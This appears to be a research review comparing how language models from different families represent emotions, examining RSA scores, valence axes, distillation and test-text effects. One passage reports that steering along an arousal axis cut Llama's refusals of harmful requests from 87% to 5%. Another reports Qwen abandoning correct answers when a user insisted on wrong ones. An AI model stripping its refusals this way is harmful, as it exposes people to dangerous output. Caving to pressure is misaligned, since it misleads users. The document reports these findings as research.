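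Repeating the comparison with new passages would be more useful, because any set of passages has its own quirks. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) checked for this by resampling its 1,200 stories per emotion with replacement and recomputing all 171 vectors to see how consistent each model's results were. Tables from models of the same family had cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.996 (these are not rank correlations), and even those small differences were larger than the sampling noise. Jeong used far fewer passages per emotion, so Jeong's tables probably depend more on the particular texts. We can't tell which way this biases the correlations. Quirks that affect each model differently would lower them, but all the models received the same passages, so quirks that affect every model alike would raise them.

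Jeong's claim ends with the phrase "different random seeds", which could also mean training the same model again from a new starting point. The study includes no such pair. The closest pairs are the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, which share most of their training. In the five main models, these versions correlate at 0.92 to 0.985.

Those scores also give a rough noise ceiling for this set of passages. Qwen's two versions correlate at 0.975 and Llama 3.1's at 0.950. If the two versions in each pair are equally noisy, each table must be at least about that reliable. The ceiling for the correlation between a Qwen table and a Llama 3.1 table is then √(0.975 × 0.950), or about 0.96, compared with an actual score of 0.74.

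So the families differ by more than measurement noise, at least in how they process these passages. A score of 0.83 still indicates a lot of agreement, but it doesn't support Jeong's description of the geometry as "nearly identical".

### How much of the score could come from valence?

A simple calculation shows that similarity in how the models separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions could account for most of a rank correlation of 0.83, so the correlation is not strong evidence that their emotion representations match in many details.

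Of the 21 categories, eight are clearly pleasant (blissful, calm, enthusiastic, grateful, happy, hopeful, loving and proud) and eleven are clearly unpleasant. Leaving out "neutral" and "reflective", there are 171 pairs of emotions. In 83 of them both emotions are on the same side, and in the other 88 they are on opposite sides. Suppose that two models agree on only one thing, which is that every same-side pair is closer together than every opposite-side pair. Within each group of pairs, they order the distances at random. The expected Spearman correlation is then:

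1 − (83/171)³ − (88/171)³ ≈ 0.75

This is about the same as the lowest score among the five models. Two such models would show no agreement on whether guilt is closer to sadness or to anger.

Real emotion vectors are less tidy than this. "Calm" and "enthusiastic" are both pleasant, but they may be further apart than some pairs of opposite valence, which would reduce how much valence alone contributes to the score. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the models agree only on valence, though the overall score can't rule this out. A better test would compute RSA among the eleven unpleasant emotions alone, where valence could explain much less of the agreement. The paper doesn't report that score, but readers could easily calculate it from the tables Jeong released.

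### Valence axes in Apertus and Gemma

Most of the other evidence is indirect, because it compares one model at a time with human ratings, as Anthropic did for Claude.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* studied emotion vectors in Google's Gemma-4-E4B and in Apertus-8B, whose developers have published its weights, training data and code. The study used Anthropic's 171 emotion words and a similar method, but only nine stories per emotion. Each model wrote a set of stories, and the researchers ran both sets through both models. At each layer, they correlated the first principal component of the emotion vectors with human valence ratings.

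The correlation was 0.76 in the best layer of Apertus and 0.83 in the best layer of Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since Anthropic used ratings of only 45 emotions and the newer study used a larger lexicon. The newer study also reports the best of 31 layers for Apertus and 40 for Gemma, which favours high scores. Still, the best scores were at least 0.72 whichever model wrote the stories, so the result doesn't depend on one particular pairing of model and stories.

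Hollowell's replication on the base version of Gemma 2 27B found a valence correlation of 0.72. The first two axes explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, almost the same shares as in Claude. Claude wrote the stories for this study too, so the close match may partly reflect the similar texts.

The valence axis appeared at very different depths in Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence through the first half of the network. The correlation then rose steeply and passed 0.6 at layer 20 or 22 of 32, depending on the stories. In Gemma, the correlation was already between 0.75 and 0.83 at layer 16 of 42, but it fell to about 0.13 at layer 17 and stayed at or below 0.21 in later layers.

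Gemma's later layers may still represent pleasantness despite this drop. Some other difference between the stories may have grown larger at layer 17 and pushed valence to a later component. The CKA scores fit this explanation, because any two of Gemma's layers scored at least 0.73. The overall arrangement of the emotions stayed fairly stable while its main axis changed.

The choice of layer matters when comparing families. Anthropic took most of its results from about two-thirds of the way through Claude. At that depth, Apertus has a valence correlation of 0.69 or 0.57, depending on the stories used, while Gemma's is 0.02 or 0.10. Someone who compared the two models only at that depth and only on the first component could conclude that Gemma has no valence axis.

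Arousal replicated less well. The second component correlated with human arousal ratings at no more than 0.45 in either model, compared with 0.66 in Claude, and the result depended heavily on which model wrote the stories.

### Evidence from Reddit comments

Two studies avoided generated stories by using GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral.

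Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They prompted each model to pick the emotion in each comment from a list, and kept only the comments where its answer matched the human label (19% for Gemma, 14% for Mistral and 21% for Llama). For every pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell the two apart, and used its accuracy as the distance between them. Emotions that are hard to tell apart therefore count as close.

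They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer. They then fitted each map to human valence and arousal ratings with Procrustes alignment, and checked the fit against 2,000 random shuffles of the labels. The fit was significant at the 5% level in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80. We would expect about two, two and four significant layers, respectively, by chance alone.

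These counts depend on the method, so they don't establish that Gemma is more human-like than Mistral. When Choi and Weber drew the maps with a different method, Gemma's count rose to 41 and Mistral's fell to 10. When they replaced classifier accuracy with cosine distance, they found significant alignment across all layers. The two-dimensional maps also omit most of the structure in how the emotions relate, because Gemma's distances had about 17 effective dimensions, out of a possible 19 for 20 emotions.

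Choi and Weber also tried Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, but excluded both because neither got more than 100 comments right in more than three categories. This is weak evidence about their emotion geometry, because Choi and Weber took each model's answer from the first token after the word "Emotion:", so a model that answered in another format would have failed. Jeong got a table that agreed well with other families from a much smaller Qwen 2.5 model, without requiring it to answer anything. Choi and Weber's study, however, covers only models that label emotions as people do often enough, and only the comments on which they did so. Both choices make a human-like result more likely.

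Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same data to study Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation on neutral comments from the average on comments with that emotion. They also prompted each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to find the mix of principal components that best predicted those ratings.

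| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, model's own ratings | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Arousal, model's own ratings | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Arousal, human ratings | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

These correlations are very high, but they measure how well the axes fit the same 27 emotions that Sun and colleagues used to find them. A regression with many components can fit even random data fairly well. For example, one with ten components and no penalty would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 with 27 random numbers. The valence result is more convincing because the first component alone reached 0.89 in Llama. No single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal.

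Sun and colleagues also applied the axes to 44,728 English words that people had rated. Valence still correlated with their ratings at 0.71, but arousal only at 0.23. They suggest that single words provide too little context to judge arousal. This is plausible, since other researchers have found the same pattern. Overfitting to 27 emotions is another possible reason.

The two studies found different shapes for the emotion map. Sun and colleagues found a rough circle, like Russell's circumplex. Choi and Weber found a V, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions spreading out along the two arms. Some psychologists also prefer the V, because intensely pleasant and intensely unpleasant states both tend to be arousing. Both studies include a Llama 3 model, so I would look first at the methods to explain the difference, though it could also come from the models. Choi and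 Weber plotted neutral as one of the emotions, while Sun and colleagues subtracted it from all the others, so it doesn't appear on their map as an emotion.

In a fifth study, *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They built English and Chinese emotion maps for each model, covering 26 emotion categories. In all four maps, every axis correlated significantly with human valence and arousal ratings. However, the mapping method had access to the emotion labels, so some of the structure may come from the labels rather than the models. Each map also contained thousands of words, and with 9,215 English words, even a correlation of about 0.04 would pass the significance test. The study is reasonable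 evidence that the pattern isn't confined to English, but it can't show how closely Gemma and Llama agree.

### Why matching people is not the same as matching each other

Several models, then, have a valence axis that matches human ratings about equally well:

| Model | Study | How the researchers found the axis | Correlation with human valence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's study | first principal component | 0.81 |
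| Gemma 2 27B (base) | Hollowell | first principal component | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | first principal component, best layer | 0.83 |
| Apertus-8B | *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | first principal component, best layer | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sun and colleagues | regression on 27 emotions, tested on 44,728 words, best layer | 0.71 |

It's tempting to conclude that these models must also match each other, but two students who both score 80% on a test can get different questions wrong. In the same way, two models can each depart from the human ratings on different emotions. If their valence axes correlate with the ratings at *r*₁ and *r*₂, the correlation between the two axes can lie anywhere in this range:

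*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B correlate with human pleasantness ratings at 0.76 and 0.83, so their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.99. It would be 0.63 if their departures from the ratings were uncorrelated. It could be close to 1 if both departed from the ratings in the same way, for example because both learned from text in which "proud" is less pleasant than raters think. We can't determine which is true from the human ratings. For arousal, the two models' best correlations with the ratings were 0.45 and 0.43, so the correlation between the models could be anywhere from −0.6 to almost 1, and we can learn almost nothing from the ratings about whether the models agree.

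These scores also leave out the roughly 60% of the variance that lies outside valence and arousal, in Gemma 2 27B as in Claude.

Direct comparisons avoid both problems, but they aren't possible for every model. Claude's weights are closed, so it can be compared only through the summary figures in Anthropic's own study. But an RSA score between Claude and Llama would require only Claude's table of similarities among the 171 emotions, which Anthropic could publish without revealing much else about the model.

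### Similar geometry, different behaviour

Two models that arrange emotions in the same way may still behave differently, because the arrangement doesn't determine how easily a model enters a given state.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated much of Anthropic's Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 171 emotions and number of stories. The vectors mostly worked as detectors, as they had in Claude. In 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the vector for that emotion scored highest of the 12 tested. When Hong changed a number in a prompt, such as a dose of Tylenol, 19 of 24 readings moved in the expected direction. The report doesn't compare the axes with human ratings.

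The vectors also predicted preferences when both models chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. The correlation between the activation of the "hostile" vector and how strongly the model preferred an activity was −0.71 in Llama and −0.74 in Claude.

But steering had the opposite effect. In Claude, adding an emotion vector associated with preferred activities made the steered activities more attractive, with a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions. In Llama, the correlation was −0.96. Hong attributes this to Llama's safety training. In Hong's explanation, a positive emotion strengthens Llama's rejection of unsafe and unpleasant activities so much that its average preference falls, even though its preference for helpful ones rises. In an earlier pilot with fewer kinds of activity, and no unsafe or misaligned ones, steering had the expected effect for all ten emotions tested.

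I wouldn't put much weight on the reversal. In Llama, adding the "content" vector lowered the average preference score by 4.6 points, on a scale where the categories were 689 points apart. In Claude, adding the "blissful" vector raised it by 212. Hong also steered at one layer, while Anthropic may have steered at several. I'm more confident that similar vectors affected preferences far less in Llama than in Claude, under roughly the same procedure.

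Sun and colleagues also saw a difference in strength when they steered each model along its own arousal axis. Higher arousal led to fewer refusals of harmful requests in both Llama and Qwen. In Llama, refusals fell from 87% to 5% at the strongest setting, although 29% to 71% of arousal-steered outputs at that strength were no longer normal text. In Qwen3-14B, refusals fell only from 89.5% to 67%, at a setting almost seven times as high. The settings may not be equivalent, because activations can be larger in one model than in another.

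Jeong also tested whether two models that behave differently have different emotion geometry, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. In one test, after the model answered a factual question correctly, a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer for five turns. Qwen gave in on eight of ten questions and Llama on two. In a second test, the models had to follow instructions about format, such as answering in exactly three sentences. Llama scored 0.85 and Qwen 0.61. The RSA score between the two models was 0.813. The paper describes this as slightly above the average for the five main models, but the average it reports is 0.834, which is slightly higher.

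Jeong concludes that the differences in behaviour must arise outside the emotion representation. That seems likely, but this test is weak evidence for it. It involves only one pair of models, and a correlation of 0.81 leaves room for real differences in geometry, some of which could affect behaviour. Neither behaviour is obviously emotional, either. There is little reason to think that a model's willingness to write three sentences depends on where it places guilt relative to sadness. A stronger test would measure emotional behaviour in many models and check whether pairs with more similar geometry also behave more alike.

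Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured emotional behaviour and found a large difference between families. They gave models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn version, more than 70% of the conversations with Gemma-3 27B scored 5 or higher, and some ended in pages of apologies or incoherent declarations of giving up. The figure was below 1% for every model tested from the Qwen, OLMo, Grok, Claude and GPT families. Google's closed Gemini models also showed raised distress.

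The difference seems to come from post-training. Soligo and colleagues had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written responses. The base models expressed roughly similar amounts of frustration, but instruction tuning raised it in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When the partial response was still neutral, the tuned Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo.

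A small amount of further training removed most of Gemma's frustrated responses. The researchers paired 280 frustrated responses to number puzzles with calm responses to the same questions, then trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. Strongly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including tests unrelated to puzzles. Signs of negative emotion in the middle layers also fell, so the training changed more than the wording of the output.

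Soligo and colleagues didn't compare emotion geometry between families, or before and after the extra training, so their results can't show whether Gemma arranges emotions as Qwen does despite expressing them so differently. A similar arrangement would be consistent with findings from other models. In Jeong's five main models, instruction tuning left the emotion tables almost unchanged, and Anthropic found that post-training mainly changed which emotions were active in Claude. If the same is true of Gemma-3 27B, its "desperate" vector would have much the same position relative to the other emotions as Qwen's does, but would be active far more often.

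## How similar is it among models of one family?

Models in one family usually share a design, much of their training data, and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Comparing them gives a baseline for judging Jeong's average similarity of 0.82 between families. Apart from one small Gemma model, models in the same family score 0.91 to 0.985 on Jeong's measure, and six Gemma 2 models have almost the same emotion geometry. But some of these models learned directly from others in the family, which probably explains part of the similarity.

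### Six Gemma 2 models

In October 2026 Hollowell followed the replication on Gemma 2 27B with a larger study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*. Hollowell applied the same procedure, 171 emotions and Claude-written stories to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Before extracting vectors from the five new models, Hollowell registered the main measures, the predictions, and how large most differences had to be to count.

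The earlier agreement scores of 0.992 to 0.996 come from nine comparisons, which pair the base and tuned models at each size, and each size with every other size within the base models and within the tuned models. Each score is the cosine between the entries of two models' similarity tables. When Hollowell compared resampled versions of a single model's table, 95% of the pairs scored about 0.998 or higher, so the differences between models are real but very small.

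All three pairs of base and tuned models had similarities within the range of the six pairs of different-sized models, so going from 2B to 27B parameters changed the geometry about as little as assistant training did. Hollowell had predicted that base and tuned versions of one model would match more closely than models of different sizes.

The two main axes also line up. Hollowell plotted each emotion on its model's first two principal components, which track valence and arousal, and used Procrustes alignment to rotate one model's map onto another's. The best rotation was never more than 2.2 degrees, so the models differ mostly in where individual emotions sit along the axes. In eight of the nine comparisons, the disparity remaining after alignment was between 0.016 and 0.049, compared with 0.007 or less for nearly all pairs of resamples from a single model. In the ninth, between the tuned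 9B and 27B models, it was 0.005, which is within sampling noise.

Comparing models through human ratings can make them look more different than they are. The tuned 2B and 27B models' tables of similarities agree at above 0.99, yet the second component correlates with human arousal ratings at 0.36 in the 2B model and 0.58 in the 27B model. The models seem to spread information about arousal over the second and third components in different proportions. Together, those two components predict the arousal ratings about equally well in all six models, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.75.

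The small differences between base and tuned versions are similar across model sizes. "Regretful", "guilty" and "remorseful" were among the 13 emotions that moved furthest at every size, and the ranking of all emotions by how far they moved correlated at 0.81 between the 2B and 27B models. Hollowell tested whether tuning specifically moves self-conscious moral emotions and found no detectable effect, but the test included only seven of them.

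How closely the models match also depends on the layer. At layer 43 of the 27B model, the base and tuned tables correlated at 0.994, but two layers later, at the end of the network, the correlation was 0.82. Hollowell traced most of this drop to the base model, whose geometry changes sharply in its last layers. A poor choice of layer can therefore hide a close match even between two versions of one model.

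### Finding a held-out emotion among 171

A high agreement score could still come mostly from valence, so Hollowell also ran a held-out test, using Procrustes maps with one overall rescaling. Hollowell split the 171 emotions at random into five groups and predicted the vectors in each group with a map fitted on the other four. For each prediction, Hollowell ranked all 171 vectors in the second model by their distance from the predicted vector. Rank 1 means the emotion's own vector was the closest.

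Hollowell fitted maps for all fifteen pairs of models in one direction, and the median rank was 1 in every pair. Random guessing would give rank 1 about once in 171 tries. Of the 2,565 predictions, one missed, in the map from the tuned 2B model to the base 9B model. The maps in the other direction added one more miss. From the base 2B model to the base 27B model, the typical cosine between a predicted vector and the real one was 0.97, even though the larger model has twice as many coordinates (4,608 against 2,304). None of 10,000 shuffles of the emotion labels did as well.

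The cosine can be this high because each fit uses about 137 emotions, enough to cover nearly all the directions that the remaining ones use. Centring didn't inflate the cosine, since the median changed by only 0.001 when Hollowell excluded the held-out emotions from the average.

The list also contains many close neighbours, so agreement on valence alone would not be enough to rank the right emotion first. A map has to place "remorseful" closer to its own vector than to "regretful" or "guilty". When Hollowell removed the valence–arousal plane from each model's vectors, 96.5% of the held-out emotions still came first. With only the two leading components, the median rank worsened to 17. With ten components, 74% came first, and with forty, almost 99% did.

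The maps even worked for whole groups of related emotions that were left out of the fitting. Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten clusters, fitted the map on nine of them, and used it to predict the emotions in the tenth. The correct emotion still ranked first in every case.

This is the best evidence so far that two models can share fine detail as well as a valence axis. However, simple word counts do about as well on a version of the test, and vectors built from the embedding tables alone pass it too, so passing doesn't show that the models' layers process emotion in the same way. The result applies only to Gemma 2, since Hollowell hasn't fitted these maps between families.

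### Base models, tuned models and two Llamas

The 0.17 difference between Hollowell's 0.99 and Jeong's 0.82 does not measure the effect of changing family, because the two scores are calculated differently. Jeong's rank correlation gives every pair of emotions equal weight. Hollowell's cosine depends mainly on the largest entries in the tables, which belong to pairs of emotions that are very alike or nearly opposite. If hundreds of pairs with middling similarity swapped ranks, the rank correlation would drop noticeably while the cosine would hardly change. The studies also used different emotions and very different amounts of text.

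The fairer comparison is within Jeong's study, where every model read the same passages and every score is a rank correlation:

| Models compared | Relationship | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | base and tuned versions | 0.985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | base and tuned versions | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base and tuned versions | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | base and tuned versions | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | base and tuned versions | 0.918 |
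| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | same family, both tuned | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | same family, both base | 0.910 |
| Nine pairs of tuned models | different families | 0.82 on average |

The five base–tuned scores average 0.95, although Jeong gives the mean as 0.927, which doesn't match the individual values. Some of the variation may come from the choice of layer. In SmolLM2, for example, Jeong's rule led to layer 13 for the base version and layer 11 for the tuned one.

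The tuned Llama 3.2 3B matches the tuned Llama 3.1 8B as closely as it matches its own base version, despite the difference in size. Within each model, the emotion vectors are furthest apart at almost the same relative depth, 39% of the way through the 3B and 38% through the 8B. Jeong concludes that emotion geometry has features characteristic of a model family, and that these persist across model sizes.

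That may be right, but it rests on one pair of models. The study includes only one size of model from every other family, so it can't test whether two Qwen or two Mistral models would also be more similar than the average pair from different families. The two Llama models also share more than a name and a design.

### Models that learned from each other

The two Llamas are more closely related than Jeong's description suggests. Jeong says they share a lineage but were trained at different times on different mixtures of data. According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 3B model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network and adjusting the rest. Meta then used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

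In distillation, a model learns to predict the actual next token, as in ordinary training, and also to match the scores that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. The teachers here were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1B*, gives the same account for both the 1B and 3B models and puts their training data at up to 9 trillion tokens.

Llama 3.2 3B started as a pruned copy of the model Jeong compared it with, and was then trained on that model's predictions. The score of 0.92 between them is therefore unsurprising, and it's a poor guide to how similar two separately trained Llama models would be. Pruning may also have kept some of the original coordinates, which would make these two models an exception to the rule that coordinates in different models are unrelated. Jeong's method can't detect this because it compares only relations among emotions.

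The Gemma 2 models are similarly related. Google's developer guide *Gemma explained* says the company trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation from the 27B model. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) says this method produced better results than predicting the next token alone. Hollowell notes that Google trained the 27B model from scratch and warns that comparing the sizes therefore mixes the effects of size and training method.

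None of Hollowell's fifteen pairs consists of two independently trained models. Each tuned model was trained from its base version, the smaller models learned from the largest, and all six share a tokenizer and training data.

It's hard to say how much distillation contributes to the similarity. It could easily make a student model's emotion vectors more like its teacher's, because the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs. If the teacher gives "scared" and "anxious" similar scores in thousands of sentences, the student gets much more information about how close the teacher places those words than it would from the text alone. But distillation doesn't force the vectors to match, since models can produce the same outputs with different internal arrangements.

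Separating these influences would require a family whose models were all trained the same way, without a shared teacher model. Hollowell proposes repeating the study on a second family with the training method held fixed. An even cleaner test would be to train one model twice from different random starting points, since the two copies would differ only in where they started.

### The Gemma-3 1B outlier

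In Jeong's study, the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3 1B correlate at only 0.19, and the base version correlates about as weakly with every other model. The tuned version correlates better with the other tuned models, at 0.53 to 0.63, but still well below any pair among the main five.

Jeong treats the base model's low scores as a measurement failure, but also suggests that it has an "immature representation" of emotion, which assistant training later organised. In support of this second idea, Jeong points to several changes between the base and tuned versions:

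- The spread of the values in the emotion table (their standard deviation) fell from 0.333 to 0.165.
- The layer with the most distinct emotion vectors moved from 9 to 15, out of 26.
- Steering the base model gave empty or repetitive text, such as "assault" over and over, whereas gentle steering of the tuned model gave coherent emotional writing.

Jeong presents this as a hypothesis based on a single case. The spread measurements are one reason the evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper's methods section defines an immature representation as one with high anisotropy and low spread, meaning that the model barely distinguishes the emotions. But base Gemma-3 1B has the highest spread of all twelve models, twice that of its tuned version and more than two and a half times that of any model outside the Gemma pair. Elsewhere the paper treats a falling spread as a sign of maturity, which contradicts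 this definition.

The apparent change from layer 9 to layer 15 is also doubtful. The base model's 16-bit arithmetic broke down from about layer 12 onwards, so layer 15 could not be chosen for that model, and the change might only reflect where the calculation failed.

A breakdown like this needn't mean that a model is immature. In the earlier replication, Hollowell had the same problem with Gemma 2 27B, a much larger model with an ordinary emotion geometry. The number format that Jeong used, float16, produced invalid values at layer 31. Hollowell switched to bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but can hold far larger numbers, though less precisely. In a spot-check, the resulting vectors were almost identical to those from 32-bit arithmetic, with cosines of at least 0.9998.

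Numerical error could also explain the high spread. For 21 emotion vectors, a spread of 0.33 means that they vary mainly along about six directions, while a spread of 0.1, typical of the larger models, means about seventeen. Base Gemma does not match the other models fairly well, so something other than valence must dominate its vectors. If valence were one of the dominant directions, the model should match the others fairly well, because agreement on valence alone can produce a high score.

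Rounding error is a plausible candidate because it is largest in the coordinates with the largest values, so it tends to concentrate in a few directions. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that one of 4,608 coordinates accounted for 97.6% of the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic in the story vector that changed most. The error was harmless there, partly because Hollowell averaged 1,200 stories per emotion. Jeong averaged far fewer passages, in a model whose extreme anisotropy makes rounding errors matter more.

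None of this rules out a real difference, since the arithmetic still worked at the layer Jeong used, and the tuned version scored much better despite almost the same anisotropy. The steering results are also consistent with a poorly organised model, but they might also occur if steering pushed activations beyond float16's range.

The Gemma-3 1B result seems more likely to come from a measurement problem than from the model lacking an organised emotion geometry. The base version of Gemma 2 2B is only about twice the size of Gemma-3 1B and a generation older, yet its emotion table is almost the same as that of the 27B model. Gemma 2 and Gemma-4-E4B both have a clear valence axis, so the Gemma-3 1B result is no reason to think that Google's models in general arrange emotions differently. Jeong recommends extracting the base model's vectors again in bfloat16 or 32-bit arithmetic. An ordinary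 laptop could run this check, since the model's weights take up only about 4 GB at 32 bits.

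## How much of the agreement comes from the test texts and the extraction method?

Jeong gave every model the same passages, and Hollowell gave every model the same stories. This prevents differences in the texts from causing differences between models, but the shared texts could also cause agreement. If "guilty" passages tend to mention apologies and "hostile" ones tend to mention slammed doors, two models may have similar representations of each emotion simply because both reflect those details.

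Much of the measured agreement depends on the texts and the extraction method. Xing and colleagues varied the texts and the models separately and found that the texts affected the emotion geometry more. Jeong found that changing how the vectors are extracted could affect it even more. Hollowell showed that word counts, without any language model, can match most emotions in one set of stories to the same emotions in another.

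### Changing the model or changing the stimuli

Xing and colleagues collected seven sets of stimuli for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL each wrote one set of about 1,200 stories per emotion. Two sets are photographs of faces from the research collections AffectNet and RAF-DB. An image generator made the last two, one of portraits and one of scenes with an emotional atmosphere.

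They ran all seven sets through three models that process both text and images: Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5 and Mistral's Ministral-3, each with about 8 billion parameters. For stories, they followed Anthropic's method. For images, they averaged the residual stream over all the image tokens. Three models and seven sources give 21 sets of emotion vectors, so one can vary either the model or the source while holding the other fixed.

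| What changes | What stays the same | Comparisons | Median RSA | Median CKA | Range of CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stimuli | 21 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Stimuli | Model | 63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.69–0.98 |

Emotion representations from two different models given the same material were therefore more similar than those from one model given different material. The gap looks small in the CKA scores, but with only six emotions, even shuffled labels would give an average CKA of about 0.63 to 0.83 for two different sources. RSA is the better measure here, although it uses only 15 distances per table.

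One face collection, RAF-DB, accounts for much of the gap. In comparisons within the same model, RAF-DB's median RSA with the other six sources was 0.04, while the median among those six was 0.75. Every source comparison that scored below 0.4 involved RAF-DB. Its vectors put disgust near happiness and fear near anger, whereas the other sources more often put disgust near anger and fear near surprise. Nine of the 15 distances between emotions involve disgust or fear, so moving those two is enough to change the ranking substantially.

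To check what the odd disgust vector represented, the researchers found the 50 test photographs that matched it best. In Qwen3-VL, people had labelled only 8% of these as disgusted, 46% as happy and 44% as neutral. With the AffectNet vector and AffectNet photographs, 80% of the best matches were disgusted faces. The RAF-DB vectors still carried some information about disgust. When they were used to choose between the six emotions, about half or more of the disgusted faces were classified correctly in every model.

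All three models reproduced this unusual arrangement. Their RAF-DB tables correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.93, as high as the best scores between families in Jeong's study. A researcher using only RAF-DB could have concluded that models share a geometry in which disgust is close to happiness. The models did agree, but on an arrangement specific to that set of photographs. RAF-DB also had at most 500 images per emotion, compared with 3,000 for the other image sources, so the models may all have picked up the quirks of a small sample.

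### Three story writers, three arousal axes

Photographs and stories differ in many ways, but the results also depend on which stories are used. The next table gives the correlation between each model's second principal component and human arousal ratings for the six emotions.

| Who wrote the stories | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
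| Qwen3-Max | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

No single correlation here means much, because with six emotions even 0.8 falls just short of the usual significance threshold. The pattern across the correlations is more informative. The three models give almost the same correlation for any one set of stories, but it changes by up to 0.5 when a different language model writes the stories. The Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL stories came from the same prompt, so differences in how those two models write are a likely cause.

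Explicit emotion words can't explain much of the agreement. The emotion's name, or its noun or adjective form, appeared in 0.14% of the inspected Qwen3-Max stories and 0.85% of the inspected Qwen3-VL stories. How clearly the stories express the emotion may matter more. When Xing and colleagues kept only the stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL could identify, the arousal correlation rose to 0.77–0.83 for the Qwen3-Max set but fell to 0.59–0.66 for the Qwen3-VL set. Selecting clearer examples therefore doesn't reliably make the arousal axis more human-like.

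Valence was steadier. Its correlation with the first component was between 0.66 and 0.97 across the three story sets, and the models again differed by no more than 0.03 on any one set.

In Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B, the arousal score depended heavily on which model wrote the stories, which may be one reason arousal replicated poorly in them. If two published studies differ on arousal, the difference could easily come from the models that wrote the stories rather than the models being tested.

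### Two of the three models are relatives

The median RSA of 0.95 between models is probably a little too high as an estimate for unrelated families. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL come from different developers, but they are related because InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3.

Without any alignment, the two related models' story-based vectors for the same emotion had a cosine of about 0.93. The cosine should be near 0 for independently trained models, as it was between Ministral-3 and either of the others. The two related models' vectors from the same stories were more similar than any single model's vectors from different writers' stories, which had cosines between 0.60 and 0.71.

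Seven of the 21 comparisons between models pair these two relatives. The other 14 involve Ministral-3, and all have a CKA of at least 0.94. On RAF-DB, the RSA scores of all three pairs are between 0.87 and 0.93, so the two pairs with Ministral-3 are not far below the related pair. Shared ancestry may raise the median slightly, but it doesn't explain why models agree so well on the same material.

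The table above doesn't show how well unrelated models agree about emotions in general, because it changes only one factor at a time. Xing and colleagues also plotted scores for the 126 pairs of vector sets that differ in both model and stimuli, but the medians leave those pairs out. It would be useful to compare Qwen's own score across two sets of stories with the score when Qwen reads one set and Mistral reads the other. If both scores were about 0.75, changing the model as well as the stories would not have lowered agreement. Hollowell recommends a similar design for the next study of Gemma and another family, in which models from both families read the existing stories and a second set by a different writer. Researchers could then trace any mismatch to the family or to the texts.

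### Evidence from other datasets

Some researchers have tested whether a single model arranges emotions consistently across datasets. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2026) extracted emotion directions from artificial sentences in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2. They then tested whether the emotions kept the same relative positions in eight labelled collections of human writing. According to Hollowell's summary, the tuned models reproduced the original positions more closely than the base models did, but distorted the distances between neighbouring emotions more.

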